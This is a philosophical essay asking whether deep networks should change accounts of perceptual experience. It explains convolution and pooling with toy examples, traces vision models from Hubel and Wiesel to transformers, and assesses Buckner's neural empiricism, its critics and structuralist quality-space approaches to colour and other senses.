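# Should philosophy of mind revise its accounts of perceptual experience in the light of deep learning?

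## The question, and how a perception network works

The success of deep learning at recognising what is in a picture has raised the question of whether philosophers of mind should revise their accounts of perceptual experience. Perceptual experience is what people have when they see a street, hear a kettle or feel the grain of a table. Deep learning is a method for training deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a web of simple units that pass numbers along weighted connections, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for a large set of examples. People can find a chair in an ordinary snapshot without effort, but computer programs failed at this for decades. Deep networks now do it routinely, and some philosophers think the way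 they do it holds lessons for the theory of perception.

An account of perceptual experience has several parts, and a finding can require revising one without affecting the others. One part concerns mechanism, or how perception gets its results, such as how a person picks out a friend's face in a crowd. Another concerns content and structure, which cover what experiences present to the person who has them and how they relate to one another. For example, orange looks closer to red than to green. A third part concerns the nature of experience, or what an experience is. It might be a state of the brain, a role that some state plays, a direct relation between the person and the thing seen, or something else.

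Much of the dispute over deep learning depends on whether people are discussing the mechanism, the structure or the nature of perceptual experience. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Buckner makes a claim about mechanism, proposing that deep networks show how a mind draws general categories out of particular experiences. Rothschild also discusses mechanism in *The New Associationism* (2026), where he takes lessons about human learning from AI and adds that they concern processes beneath the level of conscious thought. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) is about structure. It proposes that the structure of a system's experience follows from how strongly each part of the system would respond to small changes in the others, and it applies this idea to neural networks while leaving open whether they have any experience. If an engineer says that machines have solved perception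 and a philosopher replies that nobody has learned from a machine what seeing red is, they may both be right, because the engineer is talking about mechanism and the philosopher about nature.

Still, the parts are connected, because on some theories of what experience is, a discovery about its mechanism is also a discovery about its nature. Explaining why requires a few ideas from the philosophy of mind.

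### Experience, representation and function

Phenomenal experience is what it is like for a subject to see, hear or feel something. When someone with a heavy cold drinks coffee, the cup, the liquid and the temperature are the same as usual, but most of the taste is gone. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel 1974) popularised the phrase "what it is like". Nagel held that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He picked bats because they find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. It is hard to see how studying a bat's nervous system, however thoroughly, would give scientists the bat's point of view. Nagel denied that describing experiences by what they do covers everything about them, though he did not deny that they cause behaviour or that they can be described in this way. His view is close to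 what philosophers now call the hard problem, of why any processing should come with experience at all.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mental representation gives the example of a cab coming towards you. You step back, or put out an arm to hail it, and a popular explanation is that some state inside you is about the cab and guides what you do. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but they aren't representations because nothing in the tree uses them. Representations can also be wrong, as when a person takes a white wall lit by a hidden red lamp for a red wall.

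Some perceptual processing is subpersonal, which here means that the person is not aware of it and cannot introspect it. For example, vision scientists write that the early visual system judges depth by comparing the images in the two eyes. They attribute the judging to a part of the person, and the person notices only that one cup is nearer than another. When somebody recognises a famous painting, however, the person does the recognising. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels in 1969, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Most English speakers put "cute old purple house" in that order without knowing that they are following a rule, yet the ability seems to belong to them and not to one of their components. Philosophers disagree even more about how explanations at one level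 bear on facts at the other, which is called the interface problem. Deep networks are at best models of subpersonal processing, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions about experience from them needs an answer to that problem.

Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system, whatever the system is made of, offers one way to connect deep learning to perceptual experience. When you stub a toe, the injury puts you in a state that makes you believe something is wrong, want it to stop, and wince. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain to illustrate the view that being in pain means being in whatever state plays this role. In humans that state may be some kind of nerve activity, but a Martian with a silicon state that played the same role would also be in pain.

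If that is right, a machine with a state that played the whole role of seeing a cab would see the cab. But that role also includes leading people to step back, to remember the cab, or to want a ride home. A program that only outputs the label "cab" plays little of that role, so even a convinced functionalist need not credit it with experience. Functionalists also disagree about where the description of the role comes from. Some take it from the ordinary meanings of words like "see" and "pain", which results in computer science are unlikely to change. Psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology. For them, a better theory of how vision works could be a better theory of what seeing is, so deep networks would bear on the nature of experience if they improved the psychology.

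### From pixels to a label

Recognising things is difficult partly because differences in position, size, pose or lighting can change an image without changing what kind of thing it shows. Computer vision researchers call these differences nuisance variation. A chair photographed from the front may share very little, pixel for pixel, with the same chair photographed from behind.

In a toy example, each image is a single row of five pixels, each lit (1) or dark (0). Pattern A is two lit pixels side by side, as in 11000 and 00011. Pattern B is two lit pixels with a dark one between them, as in 10100. The obvious way to measure how alike two rows are is to count the pixels on which they differ. The row 11000 differs from 10100 in two pixels and from 00011 in four, so by this measure it is closer to a B than to another A.

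Weighting some pixels more heavily than others doesn't help, because no single weighted sum over the whole row can tell the patterns apart. Suppose each of the five positions has a weight, and a row counts as an A if the weights of its lit pixels add up to at least some cut-off. The A rows 11000 and 00110 together light positions one to four once each, and so do the B rows 10100 and 01010. The two A totals therefore have the same sum as the two B totals, whatever the weights, so it is impossible for both A rows to reach the cut-off while both B rows fall short.

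A deep convolutional network is a deep network for images that avoids this problem by processing small patches first. It uses filters, which are small sets of weights that each cover one patch of the image. The network multiplies each pixel in the patch by its weight, adds up the results, and repeats this with the same filter at every position. Sliding the filter across the image in this way is called convolution. In the toy case, suppose the filter covers two neighbouring pixels with a weight of 1 each, and the network subtracts 1 from every sum. A threshold then sets negative numbers to zero. Finally, pooling combines the results, in this case by keeping only the largest number in the row.

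| Row | Pattern | Sum of each adjacent pair | Subtract 1 | Negatives to zero | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | A | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 00011 | A | 0, 0, 1, 2 | −1, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 10100 | B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both A rows end at 1 and the B row ends at 0, so the rows that were four pixels apart end at the same number and the rows that were only two apart end at different numbers.

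After the threshold, the numbers still show whether the adjacent pair was at the left end or the right. Pooling discards the position and keeps only whether the pair was present. Because pooling here takes a maximum, the toy case would come out the same without the threshold. But if pooling took a plain sum instead, all three rows would come to −1 without the threshold, and A and B would look the same. With the threshold, the A rows would come to 1 and the B row to 0. The threshold is needed because, without it, any stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, which is not enough to tell A from B.

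In a real network, the image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A layer has many filters, and each produces a map of where its feature appears. Pooling covers only small neighbourhoods at a time, so information about exact position is lost gradually. The next layer then applies its filters to the pooled maps. If early filters detect lines, later ones can detect angles formed by those lines, and still later ones can detect shapes made up of those angles. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) explains that units in later layers respond to larger regions of the image and to more complex features, and that the last layer has one unit for each category in the task. Buckner's *Deep Learning* (2019) puts the usual depth at from five layers to 250 or more.

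Reusing one filter everywhere also greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. In the toy case, a layer that connected each of its four outputs to each of the five pixels would have twenty weights, while the shared filter has two. For a black-and-white photograph 224 pixels square, connecting every pixel to every position in a map of the same size would take some 2.5 billion weights, while a shared filter three pixels square takes nine. This reduction depends on assumptions that the designer builds in before training starts. According to Buckner, these are that a feature can appear anywhere in the image, that its precise position makes no difference to what the thing is, and that the answer should not depend on too many connections between distant parts. Where the assumptions hold, the network learns far faster than one built without them.

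The network learns its filters; people don't choose them. It starts with arbitrary weights and learns from its errors, usually through supervised learning, in which every training image comes with the right answer. Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* compares this to a mother who points at a drawing in a picture book and says "Dog" to her toddler.

Suppose both weights in the two-pixel filter start at 0.6. On 11000 the first pair gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1, so the output is 0.2 when it should be 1, an error of 0.8. Raising either weight would raise the output, so the procedure raises both slightly, say by a tenth of the error, to 0.68, and the output rises to 0.36. On 10100 every pair comes out negative, so the output is correctly 0 and the weights don't change. After a couple of dozen rounds, both weights are close to 1, as in the filter in the table. In a network with many layers,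 a method called backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. Training a large network repeats this over millions of images and adjusts tens of millions of weights. No one designs the resulting filters, and researchers often struggle to describe them.

### From cat neurons to AlexNet

The filter and the pooling step both go back to neuroscience. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the part of a cat's cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Some, which they called simple cells, do something like filtering. Each fired for a bar of light or dark at one angle in one place. Others, called complex cells, do something like pooling. They also had a preferred angle, but fired about as strongly when the bar moved to a nearby spot. Hubel and Wiesel concluded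 that a complex cell probably gets its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in different places.

Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a working model in 1980. His Neocognitron, as Lindsay recounts, alternated layers of the two kinds, repeating the pair several times, and learned from images without labels. It also introduced the shared filter, though Fukushima admitted, in a passage quoted in the neuroscience blog xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves that way. In 1989 researchers trained a small convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

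The networks that caught philosophers' attention in the 1980s mostly had no more than three or four layers, with one type of unit throughout and every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Their champions hoped for a new science of the mind. *Philosophy of cognitive science in the age of deep learning* (Millière, 2024) summarises the argument that followed, which was mainly about thought and language. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that thinking works on symbols with a grammar. Critics who shared their view argued that the networks either lacked that kind of structure and could not explain thought, or had it and were merely the hardware on which the symbols ran. Paul Smolensky and others replied that a network could account for the structure of thought without merely implementing a symbol system. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Rothschild quotes, dismissed the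 networks' successes as "mostly being confined to various forms of pattern recognition". That was a damning verdict on them as theories of reasoning, but pattern recognition is a good part of what one wants from a theory of perception.

Deeper networks had a better design for images, but engineers could not train them because the error signal tended to shrink to nothing or grow far too large as it passed back through many layers. Engineers made progress by replacing the smoother curves they had used before with the simple threshold described above, finding a way to give the middle layers sensible starting weights, and using graphics chips built for video games. Then in 2012 an eight-layer convolutional network, AlexNet, beat all previous systems by a wide margin on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that a program has to sort into a thousand categories. Current networks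 are much more accurate. *MAPS* (2026), which probes twenty vision networks, lists the first-guess accuracy of a standard version of AlexNet on ImageNet's test photographs as 56.5%, against 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network. Buckner complained that as of 2018 mainstream philosophy journals had published almost nothing on deep learning.

### After convolution

In 2020 researchers adapted the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list by mixing in information from the others. This step is called attention, and how much each patch contributes depends on what the patches contain. A patch showing a bicycle's handlebar can draw on one showing its back wheel in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need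 several layers to combine the two. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes the change as the replacement of local convolution by global attention that depends on content.

Training methods also changed. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) traces the development from the first vision transformers to CLIP, which learns to match images with text, and to the DINO series, which learns from images alone. *Back to the Feature* (2026) explains that DINO learns without human labels by being trained to produce consistent representations of different crops of the same picture.

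As of late 2026, most published systems that handle both pictures and words use a vision transformer. One example is the image half of Clipstral, an openly released model. Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, reports that it was the best of fourteen models at finding images and videos from text. On a new test of small details in large images, every model scored within ten points of chance, so recognition is not yet a solved problem. Most models that converse about pictures attach a previously trained vision network to a language model, though Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that the prior training is unnecessary. Models did need some capacity set aside for vision, and those without it did worse at visual questions even when Xu enlarged the rest of the model to compensate.

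Convolution is not obsolete, however. *MAPS* compares networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, each with just under 90 million weights. The convolutional ConvNeXt-Base scores 84.1%, Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scores 83.6%, and a plain vision transformer scores 81.1%. Their training recipes differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Transformers also compete with a third type of network, the state-space model, which scans the patches in order and keeps a running summary. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) swapped different vision networks into the same picture-and-language model, and a state-space model was the best overall.

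Whether a philosophical argument built on deep convolutional networks survives the shift to transformers depends on which feature of the networks it relies on. An argument that needs only depth and learning from errors survives almost intact. A general learning procedure can get from pixels to "chair" without anyone supplying a definition of a chair. This is as true of transformers as of AlexNet, and it is better supported now that several designs can do it.

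Arguments that rely on pooling are harder to defend. On Buckner's account, pooling leaves out irrelevant detail, but a plain vision transformer has no pooling between its layers. According to *Back to the Feature*, its patches stay closely tied to their locations in the image, whereas a deep convolutional network blends information from large regions. So pooling can't be the only way to cope with nuisance variation, though it may well be how the brain does it, since brains have complex cells. xcorr treats the shared filter as a shortcut that reduces the amount of data needed and that a network with enough images could do without. Vision transformers keep a version of it by applying the same learned weights to every patch, but they drop the assumption that neighbours matter most.

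Similarities between one kind of network and the brain do not automatically hold for another kind. In 2021, xcorr observed that vision transformers did well on ImageNet but predicted the responses of single neurons less well than convolutional networks did. CLIP was trained partly on a great deal of what people have written about pictures, so it gives little support to claims about what a mind could learn from its senses alone. The DINO networks suit such claims better. Their latest generation comes in both transformer and convolutional versions, according to the model list in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), so anyone who suspects that a result depends on convolution has a rough way to check.

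## The argument that deep networks explain how the mind abstracts from experience

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no vision program could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture, though a young child can. In the AI work of the time, researchers reduced a scene to a short list of facts themselves and left the program to search through them. Brooks called this reduction abstraction and considered it "the essence of intelligence". Buckner opens his 2018 article with this complaint because deep convolutional networks had by then begun to do what Brooks asked. Chairs were the hardest of the twenty kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard test, yet several networks labelled them with accuracies of 50 to 70%. Networks have improved a good deal since then.

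Empiricists hold that the mind gets its general ideas from sensory experience. Buckner argues that the way deep networks work answers two questions that have troubled empiricists since John Locke.

### Two puzzles about general ideas

People experience only particular things. They see individual triangles, each with its own size and angles, yet can come to think about triangles in general. In his *Essay* of 1690, John Locke admitted that the general idea of a triangle is odd. It can't be the idea of an equilateral triangle, or of any other single kind, because it would then leave out the rest. He wrote that it has to be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley thought this was absurd. He asked whether children really have to combine countless inconsistencies before they can talk about their sugar-plums and rattles.

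Berkeley, and David Hume after him, tried to do without general ideas. On their account, someone who reasons about triangles in general thinks of one particular triangle and lets it stand for the rest. A geometry teacher does much the same when she draws a single right-angled triangle on the board to prove Pythagoras's theorem. Its base might be thirty centimetres long, but the proof holds for all other right-angled triangles as long as it doesn't rely on that length.

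But the teacher has to know which features may play a part, and it is hard to see how she could know this without already grasping what right-angled triangles have in common. She also has to think of enough different examples. Buckner points out that for centuries everyone took Euclid's principles about parallel lines to be necessarily true, until Bernhard Riemann conceived of a consistent arrangement in which they were false. Hume noticed that suitable examples usually come to mind when people need them, but he thought nobody could explain how and attributed it to something close to magic. Buckner's title, *Empiricism without Magic*, comes from this remark.

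So Locke has to explain how the mind gets from particular triangles to the general idea, and Hume has to explain how it gets from the general word back to suitable triangles. Buckner thinks one mechanism does both.

Buckner starts from a method that works well in mathematics, which is to look for whatever stays the same under every change of a certain type. The number of coins in a pile, for example, is the same whatever order someone counts them in. This method is harder to apply to chairs. Dining chairs, beanbags and dentists' chairs overlap in various ways, but it is hard to find a feature that they all share. Buckner suggests treating invariance as a matter of degree. On this view, a perceiver needs a way of representing chairs that changes little across the usual differences between one view of a chair and another, rather than a feature that all chairs share exactly.

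### Pulling the categories apart

Buckner explains the idea with a similarity space. Each dimension stands for a feature the perceiver can discriminate, each view of a thing is a point, and the more alike two views look, the closer together their points lie. All the views of one kind of thing, such as cats, occupy a region called the category manifold. At first these regions are badly mixed up. A cat seen from the front may lie nearer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues, who liken the regions to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. To recognise things, a brain or a network has to separate the regions, as if smoothing out the sheets.

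Suppose, for example, that a creature measures everything on a single scale, and two views of a cat fall at 1 and 4 while two views of a dog fall at 2 and 3. No single cut-off separates the cat from the dog. But if each number is replaced with its distance from 2.5, both views of the cat land at 1.5 and both views of the dog at 0.5, so a cut-off at 1 separates them. A network can compute this distance with ordinary parts. One unit with a threshold gives the amount by which a number exceeds 2.5, another gives the amount by which it falls short, and a third adds the two.

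In a real network the space has many dimensions, and a single step is not enough to separate chairs from tables. Each layer untangles them a little more, until the last can separate them with a flat boundary, the many-dimensional version of a cut-off. DiCarlo and David Cox proposed in 2007 that the brain's visual areas work towards the same result.

On Buckner's account, several filters may respond to a line at slightly different positions or angles, and pooling discards the differences. Locke held that the mind leaves out irrelevant detail but gave no mechanism for this, and Buckner proposes that pooling is such a mechanism. Training determines which details are irrelevant.

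He therefore defines one way of representing things as more abstract than another, relative to a range of sorting tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that interferes with those tasks. The tasks matter because tolerance of rotation, for example, helps with recognising chairs but would make it impossible to tell a 6 from a 9.

Even with a ready-made definition of a triangle, the mind would have had to do this work. A system that starts from patches of light cannot use the definition "three straight sides" until it can recognise a straight side at any length, angle and position, which is the same problem again.

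Buckner's claim is about what a system can learn under realistic conditions, which is also what a theory of how people acquire categories has to explain. He doesn't say that deep networks can compute things that shallow ones never could. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a three-layer network with enough units can approximate any continuous function. But nobody has a way to make such a network learn what a deep one learns from the same photographs.

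Vision transformers challenge one part of this argument because they don't pool between layers. Buckner acknowledged in 2018 that the usual form of pooling might be only one of several techniques, but he thought any realistic model of the brain would need something that does the same job. His broader claim, that a series of learned transformations separates the categories, fits transformers and convolutional networks equally well.

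Buckner suggests that Locke's general idea of a triangle is a region of the transformed space. This makes sense of Locke's claim that the idea is all kinds of triangle and none of them at once, since every kind falls inside the region but the region itself has no angles. A mental picture of the general triangle would need contradictory angles. Buckner thinks the closest anyone could come to picturing the idea is a painting like Picasso's *L'Aficionado* (1912), a jumble of bullfighting motifs that conveys the general type of spectator without resembling any particular one.

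Locke used the word "idea" for what a mind has before it when it thinks, while Buckner's region is subpersonal and nobody can introspect it. Although Buckner says he wants to extract a useful insight from Locke, not to settle what Locke meant, the difference still matters for an account of perceptual experience. A region in similarity space could explain why someone sorts a new figure with the triangles, but it leaves open whether the figure looks any different to a person who has the category than to a person who lacks it.

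Buckner also limits the claim himself. He is explaining how one individual sorts things, not concepts in the sense that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, which different thinkers share and which have objective standards for correct use. He is also not offering a theory of general intelligence, which may need many other components. He doubts that a convolutional network could discover number or logical validity unaided, because it would somehow have to account for every possible reordering of a set of things.

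### Whether similarity is enough

The philosopher Jesse Lopes accepts Buckner's description of the networks but draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Edmund Husserl argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could form general ideas merely by noting similarities among particular things. In a 2023 article, Lopes holds that if deep convolutional networks abstract as Buckner describes, Husserl's argument applies to them too.

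A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. What makes these respects different? One answer is that the first is colour and the second is shape, but this is circular because it relies on the general ideas that the account was meant to explain. Another answer is that the first resemblance is like other resemblances the system has met among red things, but the same question then arises about those earlier resemblances, and so on without end.

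Lopes concludes that no amount of similarity makes two things the same. A network can arrive at something triangle-like, but reasoning needs the same idea each time. Someone who knows that all triangles have three sides, and that this figure is a triangle, can't conclude that it has three sides if the two uses of "triangle" match only roughly.

Lopes makes a parallel point about objects. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of deep learning, had remarked that a network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter by forming a category of similar pictures, without representing Jeter as an individual. Lopes borrows a term from the philosopher W. V. Quine and says that such a network represents "half-entities". To represent whole ones, it would need what Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification, the logical concepts expressed by words like "same",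 "not", "all" and "some". Lopes would supply this through a language of thought, an inner code of symbols with a grammar. Learning from similarity would bring the mind close enough to a kind to trigger the right symbol, and the mind would then use the symbols to reason.

The regress is a problem for a mind that has to notice in what respect things are alike before it can group them, but a filter doesn't have to notice anything. In the five-pixel example, both rows with adjacent lit pixels end at exactly 1 because of the weights, without any comparison between that resemblance and others. The weights also depend on more than similarity, because they come from correcting errors. Something has to determine what counts as an error, and in supervised training the labels do this. Training will push the network towards one grouping of Lopes's three figures if people label them by colour, and towards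 another if they label them by shape. So Lopes seems right that resemblance alone can't pick out a kind, but wrong to suppose that resemblance is all a network has to go on. This leaves open what could take the place of labels when a child learns.

Lopes's point about objects is harder to answer, and Buckner's theory was never meant to answer it. A network whose last layer has a single unit for "chair" cannot represent that there are two chairs in the room, or that one of them is the chair from yesterday. People see two chairs, and an account of perceptual experience has to cover that. But it doesn't follow that representing individual objects requires a language of thought. Lopes says only that he knows of no other way to do it, and his argument leaves open whether a system could learn the machinery it needs.

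### From a category back to an example

Hume needed a way to get from a category back to particular cases. In the one-dimensional example, the cat views at 1 and 4 both end at 1.5, so a system that keeps only this final number can't tell which view it started from. A system that also records which side of 2.5 the view was on can recover the original view.

Buckner thinks that real networks keep a lot of this information. He cites a 2016 study by Ha Hong and colleagues as evidence that details such as an object's position and pose are easiest to read off in the deepest layers. The result is surprising because those layers are supposed to have abstracted from such details, but it makes some sense, since it is easier to work out which way a chair is facing after finding the chair.

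Generative networks turn abstract representations back into images. To reverse a filter, an engineer can apply its weights from the output back towards the image. Reversing a pooling step is harder, because pooling discards some of the information about how and where the feature appeared. One remedy is to add general assumptions about images, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast. Another is to train additional layers to fill in plausible detail. Crude versions leave a visible checkerboard pattern. Even so, by 2015 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues had a network that could draw chairs in various poses and new chairs partway between two existing designs.

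If minds do something similar, then Hume's mysterious faculty is a set of learned transformations run in reverse. Kant thought the mind needed rules to construct examples of a general idea. On Buckner's proposal, the mind still constructs them, but without explicit rules.

Hume's reasoner also has to find examples that bear on the claim being tested. Suppose someone claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. To see that this is false, one has to think of a triangle that isn't equilateral. A network that has learned what triangles look like can generate any number of them, but nothing in the reversed transformations selects one that is relevant to the claim. Buckner gives a plausible account of where the examples could come from, but says much less about why the right one comes to mind when it is needed.

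In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf raises a related objection to Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, which takes up a challenge Jerry Fodor put to Hume. If a person has learned to associate bells with food, the thought of a bell brings on the thought of food, and Hume has to explain how. Buckner's answer relies on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them apart from real ones. Weiskopf replies that such a system can go from the general idea of a bell to an image of a particular bell, which may be a form of imagination but doesn't explain why "bell" leads to "food". The thought of a bell contains no record of what has followed bells in the past, so inspecting or illustrating it won't reveal what should come next.

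This seems right about image generators, but it doesn't show that neural networks in general have no answer. A network can store its history in the strengths of its connections, which influence what state comes next even though no single state records that history. Weiskopf mentions in a note that Fodor himself described a connectionist solution to the problem. The 2018 argument was about getting from "triangle" to a triangle, so the bell objection, which is about getting from bells to food, doesn't affect it.

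Weiskopf also worries about whether deep networks can combine ideas in new ways. Hume observed that people can imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden streets and ruby walls, without having seen anything like it. Buckner's book presents image generators such as DALL-E 2 as an impressive step towards this ability. Weiskopf cites tests from 2023 and 2024 that count against this view. Martha Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text and that several image generators relied on. It was right more than 92% of the time on descriptions such as "red cube", but scored about 31% on new combinations of two coloured objects and zero on new cases of relations like "cube behind cylinder". Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked people to judge 1,350 images that DALL-E 2 had made from descriptions such as a monkey touching an iguana. On average, people judged that the image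 matched the description only 22% of the time.

Those systems are several generations old, so their scores don't show the limits of current image generators. But Weiskopf adds that if a network is meant to show how people combine ideas, its training should plausibly match human experience, and better generators don't automatically meet that condition. Image generators learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures. Even if one drew every scene correctly, it would be unclear how much of its skill came from the pictures and how much from the language in the captions.

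### How much an empiricist may build in

Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, deny that deep networks lend empiricism much support. They think the debate repeats one from the middle of the last century. Quine had proposed that children learn language by associating words with what they sense. Noam Chomsky objected that this could never be enough, and Quine ended up granting that children have many innate dispositions. According to Childers et al., defenders of deep learning are making the same concession, which leaves them with a position that can hardly be called empiricism.

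Part of their case is that people sort the training pictures into categories before the network receives them, so what looks like raw experience is already the product of human minds. They add that leaving off the labels doesn't help if someone has still chosen the pictures from a single category. This is a fair complaint about networks like AlexNet, though it has less force against the DINO networks, which learn by matching different crops of the same unlabelled picture. Engineers still decide that the crops should match, and the photographers usually chose a subject. But a child who walks around a chair also gets a series of views that belong together, without anyone labelling them. Such groupings could perhaps replace the labels, and they come from experience.

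Childers and colleagues also object to the structure that engineers build into the network. Buckner had followed a standard textbook in describing convolution and pooling as "infinitely strong" prior assumptions. No amount of data can overturn these assumptions, because the network lacks the connections to represent the alternative. Childers and colleagues find this a surprising reversal for an empiricist. They think a better guide is Kant, who held that the mind brings a few basic categories, such as unity and negation, to all experience. Marcus made a similar charge in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. He pointed out that in 1989 LeCun and his co-authors had described the assumption that position doesn't matter as a priori knowledge of the task.

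Buckner's 2018 article already says that a mind with no structure would learn nothing from any amount of experience. He develops the point in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (2023), the opening chapter of his book. He argues there that Locke's blank slate was blank only of ideas, and that Locke gave the mind memory and other faculties for working on ideas once it had them. Empiricists and nativists disagree about the kind of innate equipment the mind has. Some equipment is specific to one domain, such as a mechanism that responds only to flies, and only by darting out the tongue. Nativists think that people need a good deal of such specialised equipment, perhaps for dealing with tools, predators or kinship. Empiricists try to manage with a few general-purpose systems, such as a memory that can store anything.

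Hume said that the mind's simple ideas are first derived from simple sensory impressions, which many readers take to mean that they are copies. Buckner replaces this rule with the Transformation Principle, according to which simple ideas first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". Convolution satisfies the principle because its assumption that a pattern may appear anywhere applies to sounds and positions in the board game Go as well as to photographs, and contains no information about specific things such as chairs. Descartes and Leibniz, by contrast, thought that practically all of Euclid's geometry was innate. Buckner concedes that some engineering violates the principle, and he finds it more suspect when designers tune the size of a network's filters to one particular game.

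This is a good answer to the objection about built-in structure, because an assumption can be strong without telling the learner much about the world. Later networks have also needed fewer such assumptions, and the answer would be worse if they had needed more. Vision transformers, for example, drop the assumption that neighbouring patches matter most and still learn to recognise objects.

The answer makes empiricism less exciting than it sounds. Some nativists now ask for only a handful of general innate concepts, such as object, agent and number, and Buckner admits that one referee could call a view "slightly nativist" while another calls it "mostly empiricist". It also isn't obvious how to count domains. Space could be one domain among many, or it could be so pervasive that anyone would consider an assumption about it general.

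Childers and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask what the networks have learned. They describe a 2019 experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took pictures of animals, added features of aeroplanes too faint for people to see, and labelled the results as aeroplanes. A network trained on these pictures then classified ordinary pictures of aeroplanes successfully. So networks can sort things by features that play no part in human seeing, and their categories may only partly overlap with ours.

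Childers and colleagues overstate the problem when they claim that features humans can't detect matter more than experience, and that this should alarm any empiricist. The faint features were in the pictures, and the network learned to use them from its input, as an empiricist would expect. The experiment does threaten the inference from networks to people, which depends on whether human vision works in the same way.

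They also listed tasks that networks of the time did badly, such as transferring a skill from one game to another or learning general rules. Later systems do many of these well. But the systems that reason best have trained on vast amounts of human writing, so their success is poor evidence of how much a mind could learn to do from sensory experience alone.

The networks also need much more practice than people do. According to Childers and colleagues, the program that mastered Go trained on as many games as a human player would get through in some 200,000 years, whereas people can sometimes learn a new category from one example. They grant that this doesn't refute empiricism in general, since someone who derives every category from data should expect to need a lot of data. One traditional argument for innate ideas was that no general learning procedure could get from patches of light to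 the category of chairs, and that argument has failed. But people may still have inherited shortcuts that make such learning faster, and the success of a network trained on a million photographs doesn't rule that out.

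## The argument that experience is a structure networks can share

The points in Buckner's similarity space stand for views of things, and nobody can introspect them. Structuralism about experience applies the same geometry to experience itself. It is the view that an experience's similarities to and differences from other experiences define it. Being an experience of orange, for example, would consist in lying between experiences of red and yellow, far from those of blue, and so on. On this view, deep networks could be relevant to experience itself as well as to the mechanism of perception, because their internal states also resemble and differ from one another. A network could in principle have the same structure as human colour experience, and researchers could check whether it does.

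### Building a map of colours

Most people can't say much about how red looks, but they agree that it looks more like orange than like blue. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes how researchers turn such judgements into a quality space, a map in which experiences lie closer together the more similar people judge them to be. Participants might look at a blue patch and say whether purple or orange looks more like it, or they might rate how similar pairs of colours are. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then looks for an arrangement of points whose distances fit the judgements, and the judgements determine how many dimensions the map needs. If someone puts red and orange 1 apart, orange and yellow 1 apart, and red and yellow 2 apart, the three points fit on a line. If red and yellow are also 1 apart, the points have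 to form a triangle, which takes two dimensions.

For hues, the map is a ring, as Isaac Newton noted in 1704, although wavelengths lie on a line. Red light at 700 nanometres is much further in wavelength from violet at 400 than from green at 530, yet violet looks more like red than green does. The ring arises because the eye has three types of colour receptor, each sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths, and later cells compare their signals on two scales, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. Both ends of the spectrum look reddish, violet slightly and red strongly, and purples, which no single wavelength can produce, fill the gap between them.

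Colours also differ in brightness and saturation, so the full space has three dimensions. It is lopsided because blues can look darker than yellows. Maps of other senses have different shapes. Pitch forms a helix, since notes an octave apart sound alike, and one model represents taste as a tetrahedron.

Research on smell shows how much can go wrong in mapping experience. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning proposed a prism with six pure odours at its corners, which he and two collaborators had settled on after a walk through a botanical garden. A critic pointed out in 1927 that Henning had no statistical support for the number six, and researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has. Methods have improved since, but every quality space is a map of what people report, as Paßler and Doerig insist. Researchers use the map in place of the experience because they have no other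 access to the experience.

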